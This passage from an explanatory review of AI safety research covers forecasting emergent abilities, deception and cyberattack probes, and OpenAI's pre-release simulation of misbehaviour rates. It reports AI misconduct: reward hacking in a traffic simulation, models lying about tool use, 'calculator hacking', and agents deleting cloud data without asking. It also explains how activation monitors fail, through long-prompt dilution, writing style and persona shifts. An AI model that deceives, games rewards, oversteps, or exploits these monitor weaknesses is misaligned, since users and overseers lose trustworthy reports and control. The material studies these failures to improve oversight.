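Abilities can also appear abruptly during the training of one model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, points out that this limits how much assurance tests of a half-trained model can give about the finished one. Researchers have therefore looked for signs inside the network that change before its behaviour does.

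Much of this work studies grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and, much later, suddenly learns to solve new ones. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained small networks to add two whole numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, so that 100 + 20 = 7. Training used 30% of the possible pairs, which the networks soon memorised. Their accuracy on the remaining pairs stayed low until about 10,000 passes through the training data, then rose to almost 100%.

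Nanda and colleagues analysed a trained network and found that it places the numbers on circles and adds them by rotation, using five "key frequencies". This gave them two progress measures, the network's loss when they keep only the key frequencies and its loss when they remove only those. Both measures changed gradually before the network's accuracy jumped. The network had already built the general method by then, and the jump came when training removed the memorised answers that were still interfering.

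To calculate either measure, though, researchers need the key frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues got from the finished network. They therefore found the warning signs in hindsight, but they did show that there was something to detect in advance. The results were similar for networks of other depths and for other prime numbers, but the task was always the same kind of addition. Simpler measures don't require the key frequencies, but they can change too late to give a warning. According to *ILDR* (2026), the overall size of a network's weights, a popular indicator, usually shifts during or after the transition.

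Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, proposes a signal that needs no knowledge of the finished network. Take two random batches of training examples, A and B. Update the network on A and then B, go back, and update it on B and then A. The signal is the distance between the two resulting networks, divided by the sizes of the two updates:

defect = ‖θ(AB) − θ(BA)‖ / (‖update A‖ × ‖update B‖)

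Here θ stands for the network's weights. If the updates don't affect each other, their order makes no difference and the defect is zero. Xu counts an alarm when the defect exceeds both 20 and ten times its starting value.

After earlier work on arithmetic, Xu tried this on two new tasks with different kinds of small network. On SCAN, which requires turning commands like "jump twice" into actions, the alarm came before grokking in 11 of 12 runs and never came in the other. On a task about nested brackets, it came before grokking in 14 or 15 of 15 runs (Xu gives both counts). Another signal, based on how concentrated the changes in the weights are, came before grokking on arithmetic and brackets but after it on SCAN.

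The alarm gives little indication of when grokking will happen. In two SCAN runs that differed only in random seed, the alarm came at step 1,500 both times, but one network grokked at step 4,000 and the other at step 16,000. Xu reports a close fit (R² = 0.99) between the time of grokking and the warning time, which is the time of grokking minus the time of the alarm. Much of that fit follows from this definition, because the alarm always came within the first 3,000 steps.

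The defect can also give false alarms. In Xu's earlier arithmetic experiments, it grew 30- to 50-fold even in networks that never grokked, well above the tenfold growth that forms part of the threshold. But suppressing the kind of update that the defect reflects delayed or prevented grokking on all three tasks, so the defect is probably more than a coincidental sign of grokking.

### Forecasts with a date

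In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) objects that researchers had proposed many such signals without scoring them as forecasts. Howe's main experiments focus on induction, the ability to continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. For example, after "Anna Kowalska" appears once, a model with this ability predicts "Kowalska" the next time "Anna" appears. Earlier research had found that models first develop a component that looks back at the previous word, and that induction builds on it.

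Howe trained 30 tiny language models that differed only in their random seed. Induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400, typically 975 steps after the component's score passed a threshold. Howe used half the runs to set a forecast interval 300 steps wide, and it contained the true time in all 15 others. Always guessing the middle of the range could have been wrong by up to 875 steps. The training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning.

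Howe then fixed the rule and used it to make advance forecasts for new runs. The interval contained the true time in all 10 runs with a wider model and less repetition in the text, and in 9 of 10 runs with a different artificial language. The component also came first in three families of published language models, although these cannot be used to test the timing for individual runs.

Howe also built models that could never learn induction, by removing all repetition from the text or giving the network only one layer. None set off the alarm. But when Howe designed a language in which looking at the previous word was useful even without induction, all ten models that could not learn induction set it off. As with simulated collapses, the false alarm rate depended on the choice of null cases.

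A stricter rule that also required the first behavioural signs of copying gave no false alarms in 33 null runs, including those in which the simpler rule had worked. The true false-alarm rate could still be around 10%.

The interval of fixed length failed too. Halving the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, made the gap between the alarm and the ability 2.3 times as long. Howe noticed that the alarm still came about 84% of the way to the ability, and so replaced the fixed delay with a ratio:

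time of ability ≈ 1.19 × time of alarm

A further test used a new learning rate, and an interval around this ratio contained the true time in all five runs. Nobody knows yet why the ratio is so stable or whether it holds for other abilities.

Changes in training did more damage in Howe's experiments on grokking. On an image-recognition task, the monitor with the best control of false alarms gave 10,400 steps of warning under ordinary training, but lost its warning time when Howe changed the training method. Thresholds fitted on either images or arithmetic did not work on the other. Howe's positive results are the strongest evidence that the timing of an ability's appearance can be forecast in a particular run. But they concern one well-understood ability in very small models. Companies rarely know which component comes before a dangerous ability, and they rarely have null runs of their largest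 models.

### Fluctuations at the transition

Critical slowing down raises the variance of some systems before they reach a tipping point, and physicists have looked for a similar signal in AI training. *Learning-at-Criticality in Large Language Models for Quantum Field Theory and Beyond* (2025) trained a language model by reinforcement learning on a single problem. The length of its answers varied most at the moment it learned to solve the problem. The same thing happened in a toy model that represents reasoning as a random walk from question to answer on a network of 8,000 points.

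The variance peaks at the transition rather than before it, and nobody can tell that it has peaked until it falls again. The rise might serve as a warning, but that would require a threshold, a measured lead time and runs in which the model never learns.

Hu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Slow Thinking in LLMs as Inverse Tree Freezing*, compared three systems: the toy model, a network with 14,000 parameters and a language model with 1.5 billion. In all three, answers became shorter while the system learned quickly, then longer as learning slowed. Briefly training the language model on its own correct solutions at the turning point improved its later results, but the same training at a later stage made it worse. The turning point helped them choose when to intervene, but they identified it from the bend in the training curves, after the fast learning had happened.

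*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) tracked several continuous measures of a model's output, including word length and vocabulary, and found that they jumped together. This makes it less likely that the jump was an artefact of scoring. But because the measures jumped at the same time, none of them could be used to predict a jump in the others.

### When a larger model does something different

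A larger model may also start to pursue its reward in a new way. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained networks on rewards that differed slightly from the real goal. In a traffic simulation, the goal was short journeys but the reward was average speed. Smaller networks let a car merge onto a highway, but larger ones stopped it on the ramp because merging would have slowed the many cars already on the highway. This raised both the average speed and the average journey time, because the stopped car never got through.

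Nanda and colleagues cite this work as evidence that 30% more parameters can be enough to produce such behaviour, known as reward hacking. Someone who tracked only the reward would have seen steady progress throughout. Pan and colleagues found abrupt shifts in more than one simulated environment, but again in hindsight, by comparing trained networks of different sizes.

The researcher Lun Wang argued in May 2026 that evaluations assume the next model will be a stronger version of the current one. A sudden jump can happen even when this assumption holds. Every model in the ten-step table is a stronger version of the one before, and the task score still rises sharply. The successful forecasts depend on the assumption. Snell and colleagues stayed within one model family, and Howe's fixed delay worked only until a change in training altered the pace of learning.

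The assumption fails in two ways. First, developers may change how they build models, for example by using new pretraining data or moving to reasoning models. They can partly allow for this by training small models the new way and refitting the forecast, as Snell and colleagues did for their second family. Second, a larger model may learn a strategy that smaller ones did not use, even when the training method stays the same, as happened with the traffic networks. This is harder to forecast because small models trained the same way might never reveal the strategy. Wang's criticism is therefore strongest for changes in what a model does with its abilities, and weaker for the growth of an ability that people already know how to measure.

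All of these forecasting methods also require someone to first choose which ability to forecast. Fine-tuning needs examples of the task, step-by-step scoring needs a list of the steps, and Howe's method needs a known precursor. Wei and colleagues noted in 2022 that researchers probably did not know all the tasks that existing models could do.

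## Do detectors that read a model's internal activity work on new data and new models?

A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a list of numbers, often several thousand, called activations. Developers use activations to monitor models, for example to detect lies or requests for help with a cyberattack. The usual tool is an activation probe, a small classifier that takes activations as its input. Running a probe adds very little computation because the model already computes the activations.

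### How an activation probe works

Building a probe takes three steps:

1. Run the model on labelled examples, such as honest and deceptive answers, and record the activations at one layer.
2. Fit a linear classifier, usually a logistic regression. It gives each token a score of w·h + b, where h is the list of activations and w and b are fitted constants. A simple probe averages these scores over the whole answer.
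3. Run the probe on ordinary text and set the threshold so that, say, only 1% of ordinary answers exceed it.

On new data, the probe may rank cases less well, or it may rank them as well as before but need a different threshold. Suppose the scores for honest and deceptive answers are each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, with an average of 0 for honest answers and 3 for deceptive ones. The AUROC is 0.98, and a threshold of 2.33 catches 75% of deceptive answers and flags 1% of honest ones. If every score falls by 2 on new data, the ranking and the AUROC don't change, but the probe catches only 9% of deceptive answers. If every score rises by 2, the probe catches nearly all deceptive answers but also flags 37% of honest ones.

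A developer could correct either error by using new honest answers to reset the threshold, without any examples of deception. But a new threshold can't fix a ranking that has become worse.

As with the detectors of hijacked agents, a high AUROC does not guarantee a useful alarm, even when the data hasn't shifted. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for AI agents that falsify information. The probe's AUROC was 0.979, but it caught only 56.8% of the deceptive runs when its threshold was set to flag 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% when set to flag 1%. If false alarms are independent, a 2% rate per turn gives a harmless 20-turn run about a one-in-three chance of at least one false alarm.

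### The 2025 deception probes

The best-known deception probes come from *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), by Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues at Apollo Research. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues describe how the main version works in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026). The training data consists of simple factual statements. Each appears twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. The probe learns to tell which instruction preceded the statement. It does not see the statement's last five tokens, so it might see "The blue whale is the" but not whether the sentence ends truthfully. This was meant to make it detect an intention to deceive.

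According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), the Apollo team trained the probes on Llama 3.3 70B and tested them on very different material, including cases where a model conceals insider trading or deliberately does badly on safety tests. Natarajan and colleagues report that the probes' AUROC on this material was above 0.96.

The probe's reported detection rate was at least 96% at a false alarm rate of 1%. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, could reproduce this only by copying an apparent error in the released code, which set the threshold from individual token scores even though the probe judges an answer by its average token score. With a corrected threshold, detection on a set of role-playing scenarios fell from 96% to 73.2%. The correction did not affect the ranking.

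Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute then compared prompted lies, where a prompt told or encouraged the model to lie, with trained lies, which came from models they had trained to hide something. One of these models assumed that the user was a woman but denied knowing the user's gender. They fitted a new Apollo-style probe to each model, always on the simple factual statements. The median AUROC was 0.91 for prompted lies and 0.75 for trained lies. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, fell from 0.85 to 0.52, where 0.5 is chance.

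Both the ranking and the threshold had failed. If the scores followed two normal distributions of equal width, an AUROC of 0.75 would allow a balanced accuracy of about 0.68 with the best threshold. On that rough estimate, half of the fall in balanced accuracy came from the threshold.

The Apollo-style probe was again close to chance when Cooney and colleagues instructed the original models to keep the same secret about the user's gender, so the extra training may not have caused its failure. They also built a probe that reads the model's activations as it answers the question "did you lie?" It did well when the secret came from an instruction, with a balanced accuracy of 0.85, but much worse when the secret came from training. The two probes therefore seem to have failed for different reasons.

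Natarajan and colleagues tested the 2025 recipe on a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, with ten sets of deceptive and honest answers. The average AUROC was 0.689, and on one set it was 0.374, worse than chance. But when they trained a separate probe on each set, nine of the ten probes scored at least 0.993. The activations therefore contained the information, but the standard probe combined them in the wrong way. Model size may explain part of the gap from the 2025 results, since Cooney and colleagues found across 31 models that prompted lies were easier to detect in models with greater general capability.

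### Features that accompany lying

A probe can separate its training examples perfectly by measuring something that merely accompanies deception. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) looked for such features by giving models false personas, such as "a staunch flat-earther". The main 2025 probe had an AUROC of 0.862 when the true answers came from the ordinary assistant and the false ones from the persona, but the instructions alone were enough to identify the false answers in that test. When both answers followed the same persona instruction, the AUROC fell to 0.438.

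Another of their tests asked for the answer to a simple sum in square brackets. The correct answer broke the format, as in "(13)", and the wrong one followed it, as in "[11]". All but one of the earlier probes scored below 0.4, so they mostly rated the wrong answer as more truthful. The probe with the largest training set, 129,776 responses, scored 0.032. The exception ranked every case backwards on a different test. Evidently these probes had relied heavily on whether an answer follows instructions.

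*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) found a similar problem with writing style. On Gemma 3 27B, a probe's near-perfect AUROC fell to an average of 0.485 when the prompt also asked for answers in a particular style, such as that of a pirate, a robot or a poet. In 29% to 41% of the "deceptive" examples, the model ignored the instruction to lie and answered correctly. The probe flagged these examples as reliably as the rest, so it was detecting the instruction to lie rather than the lie itself.

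Whether this is covariate shift or concept shift depends on what counts as the indicator. If the indicator is the full list of activations, this may be only covariate shift, because a different probe can still separate true from false answers in both regimes. If the indicator is only the probe's score, this is concept shift, because the same score now corresponds to a different probability that the answer is true.

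### Long prompts and long conversations at Google

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind developed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers trained most of the probes on short prompts and on conversations with several turns, and set the thresholds using only short prompts. They then tested the probes on prompts of up to a million tokens, in which a harmful request sat before, after or between whole repositories of code. The table gives results for six designs.

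| Probe | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Harmless multi-turn security talks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average of all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 8.2% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 5.4% | 75.4% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0% | 35.9% | 3.3% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 4.9% |
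| Attention, highest ten-token window | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 11.5% |
| Highest single tokens | 0% | 82.1% | 20.9% | 9.8% |

The first design fails on long prompts because it averages the scores of all the tokens. If a request of 100 tokens scores 10 per token and the other 900,000 tokens score −1, the average is almost −1. An attention probe learns to give important tokens more weight, but the weights must add up to 1 over the whole prompt, so a million other tokens can still outweigh the request.

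Taking the highest score avoids this dilution, but gives a longer prompt more chances to produce a high score by accident. If each window had an independent one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm, a harmless prompt with 900,000 windows would set one off 59% of the time. Kramár and colleagues selected a design that takes weighted averages within windows of ten tokens and uses the highest. It missed 3.0% of long attacks and flagged few harmless prompts, without any long examples in training. Training an ordinary attention probe on long prompts worked about as well but took 22 times the resources.

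The selected probe still missed 26.3% of conversations that gradually turned malicious, even though the training data included some. These conversations may be hard to recognise, since Gemini 2.5 Flash read the full text and still missed 13.5%. One linear design missed only 5.4%, but it flagged three quarters of the harmless conversations about security. The study reports errors at only one threshold and does not report AUROC, so it is unclear whether a higher threshold would have made this design useful.

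Google now uses probes of this kind in Gemini. In the study, Gemini 2.5 Flash handled the 8% of cases where the probe was least certain. This combination had a lower overall error than either method alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide.

### Probes for wrong answers

Researchers also use probes to predict whether a model's answer is right. The natural baseline is the model's own confidence (the probability it assigns to its answer), which can be measured without a probe.

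*Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) tests a probe on prompts that pair eight nouns with eight actions, add distracting text, and ask which action belongs to one of the nouns. The probe reads the answer from the model's activations, and a mismatch with the model's output is treated as a sign of error. The researchers froze the probe and then changed the vocabulary, the distracting text or the amount of interference. Under each change, the probe identified errors better than the model's confidence did on all six models, by an average of 0.100 AUROC. With two changes at once, it kept its advantage on five of the six. These results are encouraging, but the probe could keep its advantage over confidence even as both got worse, and every test used the same artificial lookup task.

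Applying a detector to a new model is harder, because the activations of two models have no common scale and often differ in number. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) describes each case by the angles between its activations and those of several hundred reference examples. Both models process the same reference examples, so a probe trained on one model's angles can also be applied to the other's.

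The study trained probes to predict whether a model would solve competition problems from the MATH dataset, then applied them to easier school problems from GSM8K. On the same model, the new method had an AUROC of 0.753, compared with 0.630 for an ordinary probe. When the model changed as well, the new method still scored 0.705.

But on GPT-OSS-20B, a model outside the development group, the transferred probe scored 0.524 on MATH, close to chance. A probe trained on that model's own activations reached about 0.785, so the activations did contain the relevant information. Finding the failure required checking some of that model's solutions.

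The distance between new cases and a detector's reference examples may give some warning that the detector will perform worse. Bakker and Louizos changed both the model and the data in a safety task. The AUROC was 0.796 when the reference examples came from real conversations and the new cases from a curated set of prompts, but 0.651 when the two were swapped. The new cases were farther from their nearest reference example in the swapped test. This distance can be measured without labels, but the evidence comes from only one pair of datasets.

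Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, had two models write programs and then judge whether their own programs were correct. They compared ways of predicting whether the judgement was right. For Qwen3-Coder, these were the AUROC scores when the programming language changed:

| Signal | Same language | New language |
|---|---|---|
| The model's confidence | 0.64 | 0.64 |
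| Ordinary probe | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Probe on activations that control the judgement | 0.76 | 0.73 |

For the last of these, the researchers searched for six directions in the activations that switched the judgement when their values were copied from one case to another. A probe that used only these directions lost much less performance than an ordinary one, while probes using six random directions scored only 0.48 to 0.61. The advantage did not appear on the second model, gpt-oss-20b, so the result does not establish that a probe is more robust if it reads what the model actually uses. At some of gpt-oss-20b's layers, the directions controlled the judgement almost perfectly but predicted its correctness no better than random ones.

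Performance fell further when the kind of programming task changed. When Campos and colleagues trained on algorithmic puzzles and tested on practical tasks, all the trained predictors for Qwen3-Coder fell to between 0.45 and 0.49, below the 0.55 achieved by using the model's confidence. Predictors of whether the program itself was correct transferred better, largely because they could recognise hard problems. They were much worse at choosing between several programs for the same problem. A good AUROC on new data can therefore also come from detecting a correlated feature, in this case problem difficulty.

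### Warning signals in a robot-control model

Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, looked for early signs of failure in OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. In a simulator, OpenVLA completed 57 of 100 attempts with normal images and 17 of 100 when a black rectangle covered part of the view. They trained a probe to recognise the last steps before a failure, and its AUROC was 0.972 on failed attempts with the rectangle. A simpler signal, how much the robot's actions changed when the image changed slightly, had an AUROC of 0.496.

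The same probe scored 0.689 when the camera image was shifted instead, so it had learned more than to recognise a black rectangle, although it may have responded to poor images in general. The training and test runs used the same tasks, starting positions and random seed, so even the 0.972 score is not evidence that the probe can predict failures in new situations.

The probe also gave too many warnings. Mahato and Ren set the threshold so that 5% of steps with normal images would exceed it, and the probe gave an average of 3.32 separate warnings per attempt. Some may have been justified, since the robot often failed with normal images too. But an operator who had to stop the robot about three times per attempt would soon ignore the warnings.

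### Does more varied training data solve the problem?

How different the new data looks to a person is a poor guide to whether a probe will fail. Asking for pirate language, a seemingly small change, reduced the performance of Kumar's probe almost to chance, whereas a new programming language lowered the score of the best probe for Qwen3-Coder by only 0.03. A probe is more likely to fail when the property it is meant to detect no longer occurs with something that accompanied it in training, such as obedience or a particular prompt. Failure is also more likely when the number of tokens that the probe combines changes greatly, or when the data contains a new kind of lie or task. Developers can check for many of these changes in advance by constructing examples, as von Klinski and colleagues did.

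Another option is to add examples in varied writing styles to the training data. Kumar trained a probe for Gemma 3 27B on four of the eight writing styles and tested it on the other four, where its AUROC was 0.983, compared with an average of 0.485 for the original probe. Most of the improvement came with a move to a different layer, where a probe trained without the extra styles already scored 0.921. Kumar changed the layer while training on the varied data, so varied examples may be as useful for choosing a probe's design as for training it.

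Kumar did not test the improved probe on other kinds of deception. The original probe transferred very badly. It was trained on deliberately false answers to factual questions and scored 0.147 on cases where the model contradicted its own stated beliefs.

The content of the added examples matters more than their number. Von Klinski and colleagues built a probe from simple facts and added questions with instructions to give the wrong answer, so that the true answer and the obedient answer differed. It scored 0.976 in the test with a shared persona and 1.000 in the test with brackets. The perfect score is unsurprising, because they had designed the training data to remove exactly this weakness. Their results also suggest that other weaknesses remain. On Gemma 4 31B, the "did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on all three of their tests for misleading features, but 0.171 in the test with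 a shared persona.

Training probes on more varied data without targeting a specific weakness has had mixed results. Cooney and colleagues retrained the Apollo-style probe on a broader range of deceptive instructions, and its median balanced accuracy on prompted lies fell from 0.84 to 0.81. Balanced accuracy rose from 0.84 to 0.92 on one model but fell from 0.95 to 0.82 on a closely related one.

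More varied training data helps a probe work on more kinds of cases, sometimes well beyond those that developers added, but there is no evidence that it makes a probe reliable under distribution shift in general. Similarly, detectors for tipping points could still raise false alarms for kinds of noise missing from their training data.

Another option is to use several probes, each for a particular kind of deception. Natarajan and colleagues found that the best single probe averaged 0.721 across their ten datasets, and that picking the best probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.797. They picked the probes after seeing the results, so 0.797 is an upper limit for this set of probes. It is still far below the 0.993 or more that probes scored on nine of the ten datasets when trained on labelled examples from the same dataset.

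## Can the rate of misbehaviour after release be forecast before it?

A probe scores one reply at a time. Before releasing a model, developers also want to know how often it will misbehave across millions of conversations. Most safety tests are a poor guide to this rate because developers deliberately choose difficult prompts. A model that responds badly to 5% of those prompts might misbehave in one ordinary conversation in a thousand, or one in a million.

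In June 2026, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues presented a way to estimate how often a model will misbehave after release, before it is released, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They work at OpenAI, so they could also compare their forecasts with the models' behaviour after release.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

The method has five steps:

1. Pick random user messages from recent conversations with the old model. Keep everything up to each message and discard what came after it.
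2. Let the new model write the next reply.
3. Search these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet, and add any to the list.
4. Have another AI model grade every reply for each kind of misbehaviour, following fixed instructions. The share of bad replies is the forecast.
5. After release, grade the new model's real replies in the same way and compare the two rates.

Because the conversations are real, models rarely take them for tests, as the next section discusses. The simulation covers only one reply per conversation, so it leaves out how users and the model adapt to each other. Preliminary experiments with several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

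Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.4 in March 2026. They left out business customers, the coding tool Codex and conversations with attached files, so the study's misbehaviour rates may not apply to them.

The team forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4. Eleven concern harmful content, such as harassment, and most of the others are forms of deception, such as claiming to have finished a task. The team registered its first forecasts on March 6, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic and froze its final forecasts on April 20, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

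### Results for GPT-5.4 and earlier models

These are some of the results, per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

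OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across releases. If the true rate is 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7 per 100,000.

Williams and colleagues compared how well the simulation and OpenAI's existing tests predicted whether a problem would get better or worse. The existing tests cover nine kinds of harmful content and use difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Over three releases, there were 13 cases in which the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them (92%), compared with seven (54%) for the existing tests.

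The two methods were right or wrong together in eight cases, so the advantage comes from the other five. Three of those five concerned support for extremism. None of the models had given a bad answer to the difficult prompts on extremism, so those tests could not show a change in either direction. Nobody can know in advance which rates will change by a factor of 1.5. Across all 27 comparisons, including those with small changes, the simulation was right in 20 and the difficult prompts in 16.

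### Why "no change" is hard to beat

The simulation did worse against the much simpler forecast that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2. It came closer than this "no change" forecast for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse. A test of whether the simulation was better gave p = 0.66, meaning that if the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the simulation about two times in three.

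The error of a "no change" forecast is the size of the change. Within a regime most changes are small, so the forecast is usually good. A simulation has errors even when nothing changes. For example, when the team simulated GPT-5.2 on its own conversations, the simulated harassment rate was 37.6 per 100,000, while the real rate was 56.0. The forecast of 36.5 for GPT-5.4 mostly repeated this error. The simulation was closer than the "no change" forecast for only three of the nine behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of less than 1.5, but for eight of the other 11.

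A forecast of "no change" can never predict a break. The rate of lying about tools more than tripled between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The simulation predicted this increase almost exactly, but "no change" missed it. Because "no change" repeats the latest value, it recovers quickly after a break, but by then the model is already in use. It would also put the rate of any new kind of misbehaviour at zero.

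The overall score depends heavily on a few common behaviours. If the true rate of a rare behaviour is q and the forecast is p, the score adds a penalty of roughly

q × ln(q/p) + p − q

The forecast was too low by a factor of 2.5 for fabricated facts and by a factor of 21 for calculator hacking. The error for fabricated facts received the larger penalty because they are about nine times as common. With fabricated facts excluded, the simulation would have had the better average score. Twenty behaviours in one release are too few to establish which method is better overall.

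A copying mistake also affected the comparison. The team had registered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the "no change" forecast look worse than it was. With the wrong figure, p was 0.20.

A forecaster can combine the two methods by multiplying the old model's observed rate by the change seen in simulation. For harassment, this gives 56.0 × 36.5/37.6, or 54.4, which is much closer to the observed 63.4 than the simulated 36.5 is. Across the nine kinds of harmful content with published figures, the combined forecast is typically off by a factor of about 1.4, compared with 1.5 for the simulation alone and 1.6 for "no change". The improvement and the sample are both small, but there is a clear reason to expect a gain, since any bias that affects both simulations by the same factor cancels out.

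### The largest miss: calculator hacking

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched the web. This first appeared in GPT-5.1, probably because training had rewarded the model for using the browser. For GPT-5.4, the forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the observed rate was 35.2. In 700,000 replies, those rates give about 12 cases and about 246. The previous rate was 11.0, so a developer who relied on the forecast would have expected the rate to fall by about 85%, but it roughly tripled.

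Chance is an unlikely explanation for a miss of this size. If the simulation used about 200,000 replies, the forecast was based on around three cases, and a true rate above 5 per 100,000 in the simulation would be very unlikely to produce so few.

To find the causes of such errors, Williams and colleagues ran a second simulation after the release, in which GPT-5.4 replied to messages from its own conversations. The total error then splits into two factors:

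forecast / observed rate = (rate on old conversations / rate on new conversations) × (rate on new conversations / observed rate)

Both rates in the first factor come from simulations of GPT-5.4, so this factor measures only the effect of changed user requests, which this report calls covariate shift. The second factor compares simulated and real replies to the same kind of requests, so it measures how far the test environment differs from real use. The two errors can partly cancel each other.

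The environment caused most of the largest errors. If it had been perfect, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so it must account for a factor of at least eight in the calculator hacking error. The team suspects the main problem was that it generated the replies with different software from the real service, and it has since fixed this.

This is mostly good news, because developers can improve a test environment but cannot control what users ask. But until the environment improves, a large predicted change may be caused by the simulation rather than the model. The small effect of changed requests was also measured on only one pair of similar models, released a few months apart.

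Requests and behaviour also vary while a single model is in use. For the typical behaviour, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, though the largest changes came with new models. OpenAI also adjusted the models' instructions between releases, which may explain some of the weekly variation. Williams and colleagues drew conversations from a long period and now think using only the most recent ones might have been better.

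### New misbehaviour, and models that use tools

Step 3 of the method is meant to catch problems that nobody has thought of. The team knew of only one significant new problem in these releases, calculator hacking. Their automated search, applied to a simulation of GPT-5.1, would have found it before the release. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because the test covered a single, fairly common behaviour and was done in hindsight.

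After GPT-5.4's release, a search of real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. The team concluded that no new kind occurred in more than about 0.003% of conversations. This assumes that the search finds every kind that appears at least ten times in 700,000 conversations.

Simulation is much harder for agents that edit files or send requests over a network. Letting an unreleased model act on real systems could cause the damage that developers want to forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore had another AI model imitate the tools' responses. They tested the imitation by asking a GPT-5.4-based judge to tell real agent runs from simulated ones. At first the judge mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time. When the imitating model had the original code, the original run and records of past tool responses, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

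OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) reports using this approach for the company's internal coding agents. The simulation suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often take actions users would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Monitoring inside the company found an increase of similar size. This is a useful success in a difficult setting, but the forecast wasn't based only on the old model's use, because some of the replayed conversations came from an earlier version of GPT-5.6 Sol.

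For ChatGPT, OpenAI now compares the simulated new model with the simulated old one to cancel out errors that both simulations share. OpenAI predicted that disallowed sexual content would rise 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and that the overall amount of harmful content would stay about the same. It called a change significant at p < 0.1 without correcting for the number of behaviours tested, so about one in ten behaviours would appear to change significantly even if none had changed.

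The company could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the simulation too much. As with METR's revised task set, improving the method interrupted the track record needed to judge how well it works. Running the old version alongside the new one for a release would avoid this.

### Older conversations and new abilities

Outside researchers have no access to recent ChatGPT conversations. Williams and colleagues therefore also tried the method on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024. Across GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the mean error with WildChat was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 with recent private data. When the method used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less, it was right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

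The forecasts are surprisingly accurate given that the conversations are two to three years old. This suggests that rates of many ordinary kinds of misbehaviour depend more on the model than on exactly what people ask. However, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports much larger errors for six behaviours connected with tools and longer tasks than for the rest, by a factor of about 37. That factor is hard to reconcile with the paper's mean error of 3.6 for all misaligned behaviour, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Larger errors for these six make sense, because people in 2023 rarely asked a chatbot to do such tasks, and two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages.

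Outsiders also can't usually read a model's private reasoning, which the graders use to judge whether the model is being deceptive. In the study by Williams and colleagues, hiding the reasoning raised the mean error for misaligned behaviour from 2.5 to 3.1, though the difference could be due to chance. Hiding it matters more for some behaviours. Sheahan and Carroll found that errors roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, where a model presents a doubtful answer as certain.

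The WildChat results are relevant to Williams and colleagues' warning that their method's success across the GPT-5 models is not evidence that it would withstand a step change in what models can do. If a new model can run a company's accounts for a week, people will ask it to, but nobody will have asked the old model. Reweighting the old conversations cannot help, as with any covariate shift towards cases absent from the old data. The audit in step 3 doesn't help either, because it can find new behaviour only in response to old requests.

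A small trial release could supply some of the missing conversations. But the first users may not be typical, and people may take months to discover what a model can do.

### From thousands of queries to rare failures

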